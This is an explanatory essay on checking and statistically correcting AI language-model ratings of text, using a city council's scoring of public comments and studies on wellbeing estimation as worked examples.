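Suppose that by human ratings, comments from the south side are on average 0.2 points more thoughtful than those from the north side. More of the south side's residents write in a second language, and the rater marks their comments 0.5 points too low. It makes no such error for the north side. Then:

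estimated difference = true difference + difference in average error = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3

The council would conclude that the north side was more thoughtful. The rater's scores could still correlate well with human ratings overall, because 0.5 points is small compared with the spread between individual comments. If the rater had marked both sides 0.5 points too low, the comparison would have been correct.

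Ludwig and colleagues prove a general version of this. When AI scores are the outcome in a regression, the bias in each estimate depends on how the rater's errors vary with the other variables. Knowing that no error exceeds some small amount limits the possible bias but doesn't remove it. A rater is safe to use uncorrected for every question only if it reproduces the human measurement on every text. Without a validation sample, nobody can tell how far a rater falls short of that, or whether its errors matter for the question being studied.

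They tested how much this matters on 10,000 congressional bills. Four GPT models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, labelled the policy area of each bill. The researchers varied the prompts by changing the answer format, giving the model a persona, asking it to think step by step or adding examples. They then estimated how each policy area was related to the sponsor's party and ideology, and to whether the bill began in the Senate.

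The estimates varied widely in size. Excluding the highest and lowest 5% of estimates, a Democrat's bill was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points more likely to be about health. For bills on government operations, the difference between the parties ranged from −1.4 to +0.3 points. This was the only one of 15 relationships whose range clearly included both positive and negative values, although Ludwig and colleagues report that statistical significance also varied.

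Coefficients changed sign more often when five models labeled financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts each. The coefficient linking a "positive" label to the stock's return over the next five days ranged from −1.8 to +0.5. Some of that instability may come from the regression, which also included the model's rating of how big the news was and an interaction between that rating and the label.

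More capable models do not necessarily solve this. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models score the same work tasks with the same rubric to estimate how exposed different jobs are to AI. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. One county-level estimate was negative and statistically significant when based on some models' scores, but positive and insignificant when based on scores from others.

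The council can't settle this by checking whether several models agree, because models can share blind spots. Dell and Rambachan attribute these shared blind spots to similar designs and training data. They also cite a replication of 37 annotation tasks from 21 social-science studies, in which annotations from leading models produced wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses.

### Why wording can matter little and still change the answer

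This finding is compatible with that of Asirvatham and colleagues, whose GPT ratings barely changed when they reworded the prompt. They tested whether two prompts produce similar ratings of the same texts, while Ludwig and colleagues varied both the model and the wording to test whether the estimate of a relationship stayed the same.

A small change in the ratings can have a large effect on such an estimate. Averaged over all models and prompts in the bills test, Democrats' bills were 1.2 percentage points more likely than other bills to get the label "health". Suppose Democrats sponsored half of the 10,000 bills, and a new prompt removed the label from 75 of their 5,000 and changed nothing else. The estimate would fall by 1.5 points to −0.3, reversing the difference between the parties, even though the label changed on fewer than 1% of the bills.

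A council that wants to pick out the fifty best comments probably needn't worry much about wording, but it should if it plans to compare two neighbourhoods whose averages are a fifth of a point apart. Stable ratings can still be biased, and in slides from May 2026, Asirvatham and colleagues list agreement with human judgments as a requirement alongside robustness to wording.

### Correcting a share

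A validation sample can also be used to correct the results. Suppose the council switches to a less agreeable rater, which calls 62% of the 4,000 comments constructive. In the validation sample, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.75. The 62% includes constructive comments that the rater recognized and other comments that it let through:

rater's share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

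Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (rater's share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.62 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.37 ÷ 0.65 = 57%

Of the 4,000 comments, 57%, or about 2,280, are constructive. The rater correctly labels 90% of these as constructive, or about 2,050, and wrongly labels a quarter of the other 1,720 as constructive, or 430. In total, it labels about 2,480 comments as constructive, which is 62% of the 4,000.

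Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) call this the Rogan-Gladen correction in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They warn that its result is sensitive to mistakes in the two error rates, which are estimates and can be far off when there are few human labels. With a random sample of 400 comments, the corrected share has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to random sampling) of about 2.8 percentage points. If the council ignored the AI rater and used the share of the 400 comments that people called constructive, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. In this example, the correction removes the bias but is slightly less precise than using the human ratings alone.

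A worse rater makes the correction much less precise. For the rater with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.25, the correction divides by only 0.22, so an error of 1 point in the rater's share becomes 4.5 points in the corrected share. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out how good a rater has to be before its labels are worth adding when deciding whether an AI system's failure rate is below a set limit. It requires a wider safety margin when the rater's error rates are estimated from few human labels.

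This correction's main advantage is that it can carry over to texts that people have not rated. If the rater's error rates stay the same in next year's consultation, the council can reuse them even if the share of constructive comments has changed. Jain and colleagues similarly estimated each rater's error rates from feedback that experts had labelled, then used them to estimate how often other models gave valid feedback. The largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for their best voting rule. But error rates may well change when the writers or the topic change, and only new human ratings would show this.

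### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, estimates averages and many other statistics by using AI scores for all the texts and correcting them with human ratings of a random sample. Suppose a larger city gets 10,000 comments, and the AI rater's thoughtfulness scores average 6.4, with a standard deviation of 2. People rate a random 400 of the comments, and their scores average 0.5 points higher than the AI's scores for the same comments. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.5.

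The estimate is the AI average plus the average correction, 6.4 + 0.5 = 6.9. Its standard error combines the uncertainty of the two parts:

standard error = √(2² ÷ 10,000 + 1.5² ÷ 400) = √(0.0004 + 0.0056) = about 0.08

If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2.4, an estimate from those 400 ratings alone would have a standard error of 2.4 ÷ √400 = 0.12. Without the AI scores, people would have to rate about 950 comments to match the precision of the combined estimate.

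Precision improves because the differences between human and AI scores vary less than the human scores do. If the AI scores were so erratic that these differences had a standard deviation of 3, the standard error would be 0.15, and the city would do better to use only the human ratings. Later versions of the method avoid most of this loss of precision by giving poor AI scores less weight.

Ludwig and colleagues apply the same idea to relationships between variables. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the council would use the validation sample to estimate the difference in average error, −0.5, and subtract it from the AI estimate of −0.3. This gives the true difference of 0.2, apart from sampling error.

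They tested this correction on the congressional bills, whose policy areas trained people had labelled. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for only 250 of them. A 95% confidence interval should contain the right answer 95% of the time. With uncorrected labels from GPT-5-nano, the intervals contained it 78% of the time for the median combination of prompt and relationship, and less than 39% of the time for the worst 5% of combinations. With the correction, they contained it 91% to 95% of the time in nearly all cases. The corrected estimates also had smaller average errors than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, and results were similar with only 125 labels.

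The correction also makes it harder to choose a prompt for the result it gives. Without the correction, a council could try prompts until one favoured its preferred neighbourhood. If the council corrects each prompt's results against the same human standard, all the prompts estimate the same quantity, so it gains less by switching.

These methods correct averages, shares and relationships, but not the scores of individual comments. If the rater gave a comment a 3 and people would have given it a 7, adding 0.5 to every score hardly helps. A city that uses scores to decide whose comment appears at the top of the page still depends on the uncorrected ranking.

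### Tuning on the validation sample

When the council sees where the rater disagrees with people, it will want to improve the rubric and try again. That is sensible, but each round also fits the rubric to quirks of the sampled comments.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from rating software code quality. After tuning on 15 directories of code, the AI rater's scores for those directories exactly matched the reference scores 80% of the time. With the same prompt, its scores matched for only 51.9% of the full set of 54 directories. If its scores for the first 15 didn't change, it matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

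This is one engineer's report on a small set, and tuning may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored the first 15 directories, but the reference scores for the other 39 came from a language model tuned to the engineers' scores. The rater's scores may have matched the model's less closely than they matched the engineers'.

Luck alone can produce a gap nearly this large, though. Suppose the council tries 20 prompts on 15 comments, and each prompt would match people on 52% of comments in the long run. If the prompts' successes are independent, the best of the 20 will match people on about 75% of the 15 comments on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one reaches 80%. Real prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same comments, which reduces the effect, but the winner's score still overstates how well it matches people.

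Ludwig and colleagues suggest using validation data both to choose a model and prompt and to correct the results. With only a few hundred human ratings, it is safer to split them at random before anyone starts tuning. The council could use 150 of its 400 comments to revise the rubric repeatedly, and keep the other 250 unseen until the rubric is final. It would then calculate the error rates and corrections from those 250 only. If it revises the rubric again after seeing these results, it needs new human ratings for the next test.

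## Checking scores when human judgment is itself imperfect

The council has so far treated its two readers' ratings as correct, but the readers may well give the same comment a 3 and a 7. One of them may have been tired and would give it a 6 tomorrow, or both may have read it carefully and disagree about whether an angry comment can be thoughtful. They can also agree and be wrong, as when both give an 8 to a beautifully written comment that gives no reasons. Noise, disagreement on principle and shared mistakes need different remedies, and correcting for noise can hide a shared mistake.

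Readers of published research often can't tell how good the human ratings were. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* examined 956 articles in four leading psychology journals. About a fifth used open-ended data that people had coded, and only about a third of those articles gave enough detail to replicate the coding or judge its validity.

### How noise limits agreement

Noise lowers the correlation between two raters even if both are measuring exactly the same thing. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904. If the raters' random errors are independent, then:

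observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one rater × reliability of the other)

Noise in the ratings lowers the correlation between an AI rater's scores and a person's below the true correlation, which is what it would be without noise. Suppose two people's ratings of the same comments correlate at 0.64, which gives the reliability of one person's ratings, and the AI's scores from two separate runs correlate at 0.95. Even if the AI and the person measured exactly the same thing, their scores would correlate at only √(0.64 × 0.95), or about 0.78.

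An observed correlation of 0.70 is close to this ceiling. Dividing it by the ceiling, 0.78, gives an estimated true correlation of 0.90, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from noise in the human ratings.

The council can raise the ceiling by averaging several people's ratings. If one person's ratings have reliability r, the average of k people's ratings has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

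| People per comment | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation with the AI | Correlation expected for this AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

In this example, the AI's scores agree more closely with one person's scores (0.70) than a second person's do (0.64), because the AI's are less noisy. This may partly explain why GPT-5 matched the human average better than the typical human rater did on many of the variables Asirvatham and colleagues tested. A less noisy rater can match the average better even if it understands the texts slightly less well.

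The council's AI rater may not be this steady, though. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language models often gave the same text different scores on different runs, and that in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary. The council can check for this by running the rater twice on the validation sample.

Some researchers want to drop human ratings from such tests. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) check whether a model makes the same choice when two answers swap places, and whether its choices form a consistent ranking. The best of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were also inconsistent, on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

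Models that did well on these checks also tended to do well on two tests with reference answers (rank correlations were about 0.8 to 0.9), so consistency is a useful sign when comparing models. But a rater that always chose the more fluent comment would pass both checks perfectly.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Averaging doesn't help when people disagree on principle. If half the readers give the furious account of a near miss an 8 and half give it a 2, the average of 5 represents nobody's opinion. To find out whether readers disagree or are just inconsistent, the council could ask them to rate some of the comments again a few weeks later. If each reader's second ratings closely match the first but the readers still differ from one another, the differences come mainly from disagreement.

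Some disagreement comes from vague or changing instructions. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers use SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people rated for fluency and other qualities. Of three papers that asked AI raters to judge fluency, only one used the definition given to the human raters. The AI raters also used different scales, and some scored summaries alone or in pairs, whereas people had compared five at a time. Low agreement could therefore just mean that people and models were given different tasks.

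Even a clear rating question can have more than one reasonable answer. The comment "Have you ever pushed a pram down that road?" could be read as respectful or disrespectful, and a reader who has to tick one box may think either would do. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can lead a council to choose the wrong AI rater, because people and models may pick different answers when more than one is reasonable.

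Suppose people rate 100 comments as respectful or disrespectful and consider both answers reasonable for 40 of them. When they have to choose, they mark 32 of the 40 as disrespectful and 8 as respectful. Rater X also accepts both answers for all 40, but always picks "respectful" when it has to choose. Rater Y accepts only "disrespectful" for the same 40. Both raters match people on the other 60.

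| AI rater | Agreement with people when each gives one answer | Agreement when each gives all reasonable answers |
|---|---|---|
| X | 68% | 100% |
| Y | 92% | 60% |

With the usual test, the council would choose Y. If it then hid every comment for which Y accepted only the label "disrespectful", it would hide 40 comments that people thought could be read either way.

A majority vote among more people does not solve this. Suppose 30% of readers think only "disrespectful" is reasonable for the pram comment, 20% think only "respectful" is, and 50% accept both. If readers in the last group choose "disrespectful" four times out of five, the comment gets that label from 30% + 40% = 70% of all readers. If they choose it one time in five, the total is 30% + 10% = 40%, so the majority verdict changes even though nobody interprets the comment differently.

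In 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the standard test could select a rater that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their own test selected. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gave a worst case of 34%, based on five models rating the toxicity of online comments.

One proposed solution is to let people and models select every answer they consider reasonable. Another is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable. According to the earlier version, prediction-powered inference and Bradley-Terry scores can inherit the problem if they rely on human ratings that allow only one answer.

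These changes record disagreement but don't resolve it. If the two councillors still have different ideas of thoughtfulness, the council could write a rubric for each and publish both sets of scores. Conclusions that hold under both rubrics don't depend on settling the disagreement.

### Mistakes that people share

Trained coders can agree with each other and still misunderstand what a respondent meant. Survey researchers tested this by having respondents answer an open question and then sort their own answers into categories. The respondents' choices differed significantly from the categories researchers assigned using an established codebook. The codebook also misrepresented the views of some demographic groups more than others.

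The writer is not always right either, since someone who wrote a taunt may later call it an honest question. But she knows things about her intentions that no coder can see, just as she does about her satisfaction with life. The council could ask a random sample of commenters what they meant and check whether its readers misunderstood some groups more often than others.

Shared mistakes are harder to deal with than noise because an AI rater can look better by making the same ones. Suppose quality, fluency and random noise vary independently across comments, each with a variance of 1. People are supposed to rate quality but also reward fluency:

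human score = quality + fluency + noise

One AI rater also rewards fluency, as people do, but has its own independent noise. A second ignores fluency, so its score is quality + noise. The correlation between two scores is the variance they share, divided by the square root of the product of their total variances. The first AI rater's score shares quality and fluency with people's scores, so its correlation with them is 2 ÷ √(3 × 3), or 0.67. The second's shares only quality, so its correlation is 1 ÷ √(2 × 3), or 0.41.

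| AI rater | Correlation with people | The same, corrected for noise | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards fluency | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Ignores fluency | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the council chooses by agreement with people, it picks the worse rater. Spearman's formula makes this mistake more tempting. Two people's ratings correlate at 0.67, and so do two runs of the rater that rewards fluency, so the highest correlation the formula allows between that rater and a person is also 0.67. The rater reaches this ceiling and appears perfect because the formula counts everything the people share as truth, including their liking for fluent prose.

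Recruiting more people doesn't correct the ranking. With a very large panel, the noise in the human average disappears, but the correlations become 0.82 for the rater that rewards fluency and 0.50 for the one that ignores it, so the wrong rater is still ahead, and by a wider margin.

The variances in this example are invented, but there is evidence that people and machines make similar mistakes. Before language models were in common use, *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions* (He and Schonlau, 2021) compared how people and statistical models sorted survey answers into categories. A model's errors correlated with a person's about as strongly as two people's errors correlated with each other. Two very different models also made such similar errors that He and Schonlau considered a second automated coder redundant.

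### Inferring the truth from several raters

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for finding the right answers when no single rater is trustworthy. It starts with a guess, such as the majority answer for each comment, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then re-estimates the probable answers, giving more weight to raters that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

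For yes-or-no questions, three raters can be enough. Their answers to one comment can form eight patterns. Because their frequencies add up to 100%, the council has seven independent figures. It also has seven unknowns, which are the true share of constructive comments and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.

A simpler case shows how this works. Suppose each rater is equally accurate on constructive comments and on the rest. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if p and q are their accuracies and their errors are independent:

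agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Let a rater's skill be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that guessing at random gives 0 and perfection gives 1. The equation then becomes:

2 × agreement − 1 = skill of one rater × skill of the other

Raters A and B agree on 74% of comments, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of each pair's skills are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that include A and dividing by the third gives A's skill squared, 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so A's skill is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same steps give accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C, and none of them requires knowing the right answers.

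This only works if the errors are independent once we know the truth about a comment. If B gets a constructive comment wrong, that must not make C more likely to get it wrong too. Suppose B and C share some mistakes because they have similar training data, so they agree on 80% of comments instead of 62%, while their actual accuracies and their agreement with A stay the same.

| Rater | Actual accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share mistakes |
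|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best rater now appears to be the worst, because the method counts the extra agreement between B and C as evidence that both are accurate.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced matches 13% and 33% of the time.

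Using models from different companies only modestly reduces shared errors. On the larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different companies and basic architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Coming from the same company raised that rate by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. One Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between the two models.

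More accurate models also shared more of their errors. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect by comparing models. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks when they were right and the key was wrong.

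Rating texts is different from answering exam questions, so Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well CVs fitted job descriptions. They subtracted human ratings from the models' scores to get each model's errors. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because whenever a human rating was too low, every model's error on that CV looked too high. This would create some correlation even between models that erred independently.

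Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, tested whether errors in AI labels are independent on texts that social scientists study. The labels covered the policy areas of congressional bills and the tone of congressional speeches about immigration, and the researchers treated human labels as the truth. They calculated how often each combination of two AI labels should occur if the errors were independent, then compared this with how often it did occur.

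For two prompts given to the same model, the mismatch was three to six times the threshold for statistical significance on the bills, and eight to twenty times on the speeches. Errors were also strongly correlated across models. The multiples reflect the strength of the evidence, so they would grow with more texts even if the correlation did not. Also, when a human label is wrong and two models both contradict it, the test counts this as a shared error by the models. The results still give the council good reason not to rely on Dawid and Skene's method with a panel of chatbots.

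### Evidence that doesn't depend on agreement

The council's best option is probably to get better human ratings for fewer comments. Dell and Rambachan point out that researchers used to compromise on quality because people had to label everything. Now that AI can label the rest, researchers can have domain experts write a careful rubric, settle the borderline cases and apply it to a small sample. These ratings correct the AI scores as any other validation sample would, but they follow a standard the council would defend.

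In the fluency example, suppose experts learn to ignore fluency but are as noisy as the original readers. Their ratings correlate at 0.50 with the AI rater that ignores fluency and at 0.41 with the one that rewards it, so the better rater now scores higher. But with one expert rating for each of 100 comments, the worse rater would still score higher by chance about one time in six. For the same amount of work, rating more comments reduces this error more than collecting more ratings of each comment. With one rating for each of 400 comments, the worse rater would score higher about one time in forty, compared with about one time in twelve if four experts each rated the same 100 comments.

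The council can also compare the scores with something that should be unrelated to them, which social scientists call a test of discriminant validity. In the example, a separate measure of fluency would have a correlation of 0.58 with the rater that rewards fluency and 0 with the other, so the council could find the fault without knowing the quality of any comment. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that language models mix up fluency and relevance. In real consultations, people who think carefully may also write better, so some correlation with fluency would be legitimate. Rewriting the same comments in smoother English avoids this problem because their content stays the same.

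Scores should also correlate with other measures of the same construct, such as the number of separate reasons a person finds in each comment. This evidence, called convergent validity, is weaker if the other measure could have the same bias. Agreement between the AI rater and ordinary readers is also a test of convergent validity, which is why Chehbouni and colleagues think researchers have relied on it too heavily.

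Later outcomes can provide evidence that no rater controls. For example, the council could check whether high-scoring comments raise more of the points that planners later adopt, as long as the planners haven't seen the scores. But adoption will depend on much besides thoughtfulness. If adoption has a correlation of 0.3 with thoughtfulness and none with fluency, it will have a correlation of 0.21 with the better AI rater's scores and 0.17 with the worse one's. The council would need most of its 4,000 comments to detect that difference. Fluent writing may also sway planners, in which case adoption would be biased in the same way as the readers' judgments.

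If none of this produces a single trustworthy figure, the council can calculate a range, an approach economists call partial identification. Suppose two AI raters agree that 55% of the comments are constructive and 30% are not, but disagree on the remaining 15%. The council assumes that both raters are wrong about at most 5% of all comments.

The lowest possible share of constructive comments is then 55 − 5 = 50%, if all the shared errors are among the comments both accepted and every disputed comment is unconstructive. The highest is 55 + 5 + 15 = 75%. If shared errors affect at most 1% of comments, the range narrows to 54–71%.

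The range is wide, but the council can still say that most comments were constructive as long as fewer than 5% fooled both raters. Dell and Rambachan describe a more general version of this method, which also assumes limits on how often each rater is wrong and uses linear programming to find the ends of the range.

They suggest basing the limits on AI benchmarks, but warn that existing ones mostly test exam questions and programming. Nobody knows how well those results predict an AI's ability to judge thoughtfulness. The council would do better to estimate the limits from its expert sample.

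### Is thoughtfulness whatever the model measures?

Someone might object that this effort is unnecessary. If experts' judgments are also flawed, the council could define thoughtfulness as the score a particular model gives with a particular prompt, which would make the scores correct by definition.

Dell and Rambachan see difficulties with this view. They used GPT, Claude and Gemini models to measure the difference in tone between the two parties' immigration speeches, and the size and statistical significance of that difference depended on the model and the prompt. If each combination of model and prompt defines its own construct, these results do not conflict, because they are about different things. The construct would also change whenever a company replaced its model.

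There is a case for this view, because human measurement also depends on definitions. Dell and Rambachan themselves define a construct by the procedure a researcher would follow with unlimited time and money, such as having experts apply a detailed rubric. A model's output can also define the construct if someone is prepared to defend it as the best available judgment. The output can also be enough if the council only wants to predict something, because an accurate prediction is useful whatever the score is called.

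If thoughtfulness is defined as whatever the model measures, a resident who gets a 3 has no grounds to dispute her score, even if it doesn't reflect her main point. The council couldn't describe higher scores for fluent writing as a bias either. This makes the definition a poor choice for scores that affect people, who need some way to show that a score is mistaken.

Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, argues that no test could show that AI has become better than people at judging values. Asking ordinary users won't work because they are fallible, and asking people with a reputation for wisdom assumes that we already know who judges well. A list of features that people associate with beauty or goodness doesn't help either, since someone has to decide that those features are the ones that matter.

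Prewitt also describes how AI could appear to improve without doing so. Suppose a model's verdicts match people's on 70% of comments. If people then adopt its verdicts without thinking on a random half of the comments, the match rises to 85% (50% plus half of 70%), although the model hasn't changed. Chess players can safely learn from computers because the rules determine who wins, but in questions of value we have no such check on whether the machine's advice is making us better or worse.

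He goes too far in concluding that such measurements will never tell us anything worth taking seriously. The council can show that a rater rewards fluent filler without knowing how thoughtful any comment really is. It can also find raters that ignore the rubric or contradict themselves. These tests can expose specific faults, but passing them wouldn't prove that a model has good judgment.

His warning about deference is harder to answer. Hiding the AI scores from human readers prevents direct influence, but it can't undo the influence of years of using chatbots to form opinions. The council could keep this year's human ratings and ask new readers to rate the same comments in a few years. If the new ratings are closer to the AI's original scores, the council won't be able to tell from the ratings alone whether people have learned from the AI or merely come to defer to it.

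## Scoring wellbeing

The council can ask residents whether they are satisfied with their lives, whereas nobody has the authority to settle how thoughtful a comment is. Residents' answers are therefore the obvious standard for judging AI estimates of wellbeing, although people answer inconsistently, which limits how closely any estimate can match them. Surveys are also slow and expensive, so researchers have tested whether language models can estimate wellbeing from what people write or from facts about them.

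Wellbeing can mean momentary feeling, life evaluation or flourishing. Momentary feeling is how pleasant or unpleasant someone's experience is right now. Life evaluation is a person's judgment of their life as a whole, which surveys usually record as a number up to 10. Flourishing is broader. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition by Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard, "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", which includes health, relationships, character and sense of purpose.

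Suppose a resident writes, "Sat outside the bakery this morning and could actually hear the birds." This is decent evidence of how she felt that morning but weak evidence of how satisfied she is with her life, since people who are dissatisfied with their lives also enjoy quiet mornings. The council can learn almost nothing from it about whether she is flourishing, which depends on her health, friendships and finances.

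### Scoring what people wrote

Some of the most accurate estimates come from a study of baseball fans. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to guess how about 10,000 fans had rated their day, from 0 to 10, after attending games of five Major League Baseball teams. The model saw only each fan's written explanation of the rating. Its guesses correlated with the fans' ratings at 0.82, and 67% were within one point, but on average they were about one point too low.

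This is close to the easiest version of the task. The fans were explaining the same rating that the model had to guess, and some nearly stated it ("11/10 amazing experience"). They were also rating a day out, which is much narrower than rating a whole life. The researchers work for Dimension Labs, the company whose text-analysis platform did the scoring.

Hong and colleagues think the guesses were low because fans rated the whole day but wrote about the moments that stood out most, which are often the annoying ones. The ratings also reflected everything too ordinary to mention, and perhaps years of loyalty to the team. One fan who gave the day a 10 wrote that everything was great except the $40 parking, and the model guessed 5. Another wrote "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2" because the team had lost, and the model guessed 2.

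| Fan's own rating | Average error of the AI score | AI scores within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | +1.20 | 63% |
| 3–6 | −1.23 | 49% |
| 7–8 | −1.64 | 54% |
| 9–10 | −0.76 | 83% |

The gap was largest for fans who gave a 7 or 8. They had a good day but often wrote about what went wrong. Scores for the unhappiest fans were too high, though part of that error is unavoidable because a guess for someone who gave a 0 can't be too low. Adding one point to every score would fix the average but increase the errors for the unhappiest fans.

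Hong and colleagues say they can't rule out that scale compression caused some of the gap. It probably wasn't the main cause, because the AI scores were slightly more spread out than the fans' ratings. The scores had a standard deviation of about 2.9, calculated from the paper's table of errors at each rating, compared with 2.6 for the ratings. Many fans who gave high ratings got AI scores of 2 to 4, which fits the idea that their texts dwelt on complaints.

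The mismatch could also arise because the model gives too much weight to phrases like "rip off". Having people guess the ratings from the same texts would test this. If they also guess 5 for the fan who complained about parking, her text doesn't convey her overall opinion, but if they guess 9, the model misread it. Hong and colleagues expect that people would miss the ratings too, but they didn't test this. They also advise companies to treat a widening gap between text and ratings as an early warning that satisfaction will fall, though they haven't shown that the gap predicts anything.

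*The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* (Bonner, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used the ordinary posts of 2,644 American Facebook users in full-time work. Like most text, these posts weren't written to explain a rating. The users also rated how well 15 adjectives covering happiness, meaning and psychological richness described their lives. Psychological richness means having varied and interesting experiences, even if they are not always pleasant. The researchers then predicted these ratings from word counts and topics in the posts, without a language model.

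| | Correlation using age, gender, income and education | Correlation after adding the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Meaning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Psychological richness | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Only the improvement for richness was statistically significant. A language model might do better than word counts, but it would have the same posts to work with. Bonner and colleagues suspect that Facebook encourages people to share good news and leave out more complicated experiences.

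The posts showed that a single score from negative to positive would miss differences in richness. People who wrote about anxiety or politics tended to report less happiness but more richness, while those who wrote about video games or sport tended to report less richness. Happiness and meaning were much harder to tell apart. Their questionnaire scores correlated at 0.71, and every theme associated with more meaning was also associated with more happiness.

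Text may be more useful as an addition to a questionnaire. *A Novel Framework for Augmenting Rating Scale Tests with LLM-Scored Text Data* (Watson, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) tested this for depression, only one part of wellbeing, with 693 high-school students in Shaanxi, China. The students answered a questionnaire, wrote an essay and completed 12 sentences. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored each of the 13 texts for depression using four different prompts. For each text, the researchers kept the prompt whose scores added the most information to the 19 questions in the final questionnaire.

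Information here means 1 divided by the square of the standard error of a student's estimated depression, and the information from separate questions adds up. In a test on 231 other students from the group, the texts added up to as much information as 6.3 average questions. Going from 19 questions to the equivalent of 25.3 would reduce the standard error by about 13% (1 − √(19 ÷ 25.3)). Watson and colleagues also report a gain equal to 16 questions, but that comes from invented students whose answers a language model wrote to match a given level of depression.

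The calculation assumes that errors on different items are independent once we know how depressed a student is. A model that mistakes a gloomy writing style for depression would do so on all 13 texts, so the real gain could be smaller. The researchers also chose prompts by how well their scores fitted the questionnaire, so the texts can't correct a mistake built into it. But the combined estimates explained students' separate ratings of their suicidal intentions better than the questionnaire alone did, so the texts probably added real information.

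### Predicting satisfaction from a profile

A model can also estimate someone's life satisfaction without reading anything she wrote. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. The researchers gave four language models a profile of each person, including her age, income, health, marital status and how much freedom she felt she had, and asked how satisfied she was with her life. They compared the models with two standard regressions.

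The regressions had a mean absolute error of 1.37 points, and the language models had errors of 1.57 to 1.80. However, the researchers fitted the regressions to the satisfaction answers of 80% of the respondents and tested them on the rest, but gave the language models none of those answers. The comparison is fair if someone already has a survey and wants the best way to fill gaps in it, but it puts the models at a disadvantage as a test of how well they can predict wellbeing in general.

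Even so, a mean error of 1.80 is poor. Answers in this survey have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so if they followed a normal distribution, guessing the true average for everyone would produce a mean error of about 1.75. The models may look slightly worse than they were because the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 10, while the survey's scale starts at 1.

All the methods, including regression, made their largest errors for people with low satisfaction, and the problem was worst for the language models. Compared with the survey, the language models overestimated the importance of education and democracy to satisfaction and underestimated that of income and perceived freedom. Differences between countries also nearly disappeared in their predictions. After the researchers accounted for personal characteristics, average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United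 States to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions for most countries were within half a point of the United States. People in Mexico and Colombia were more satisfied than the models predicted, and people in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe were less satisfied.

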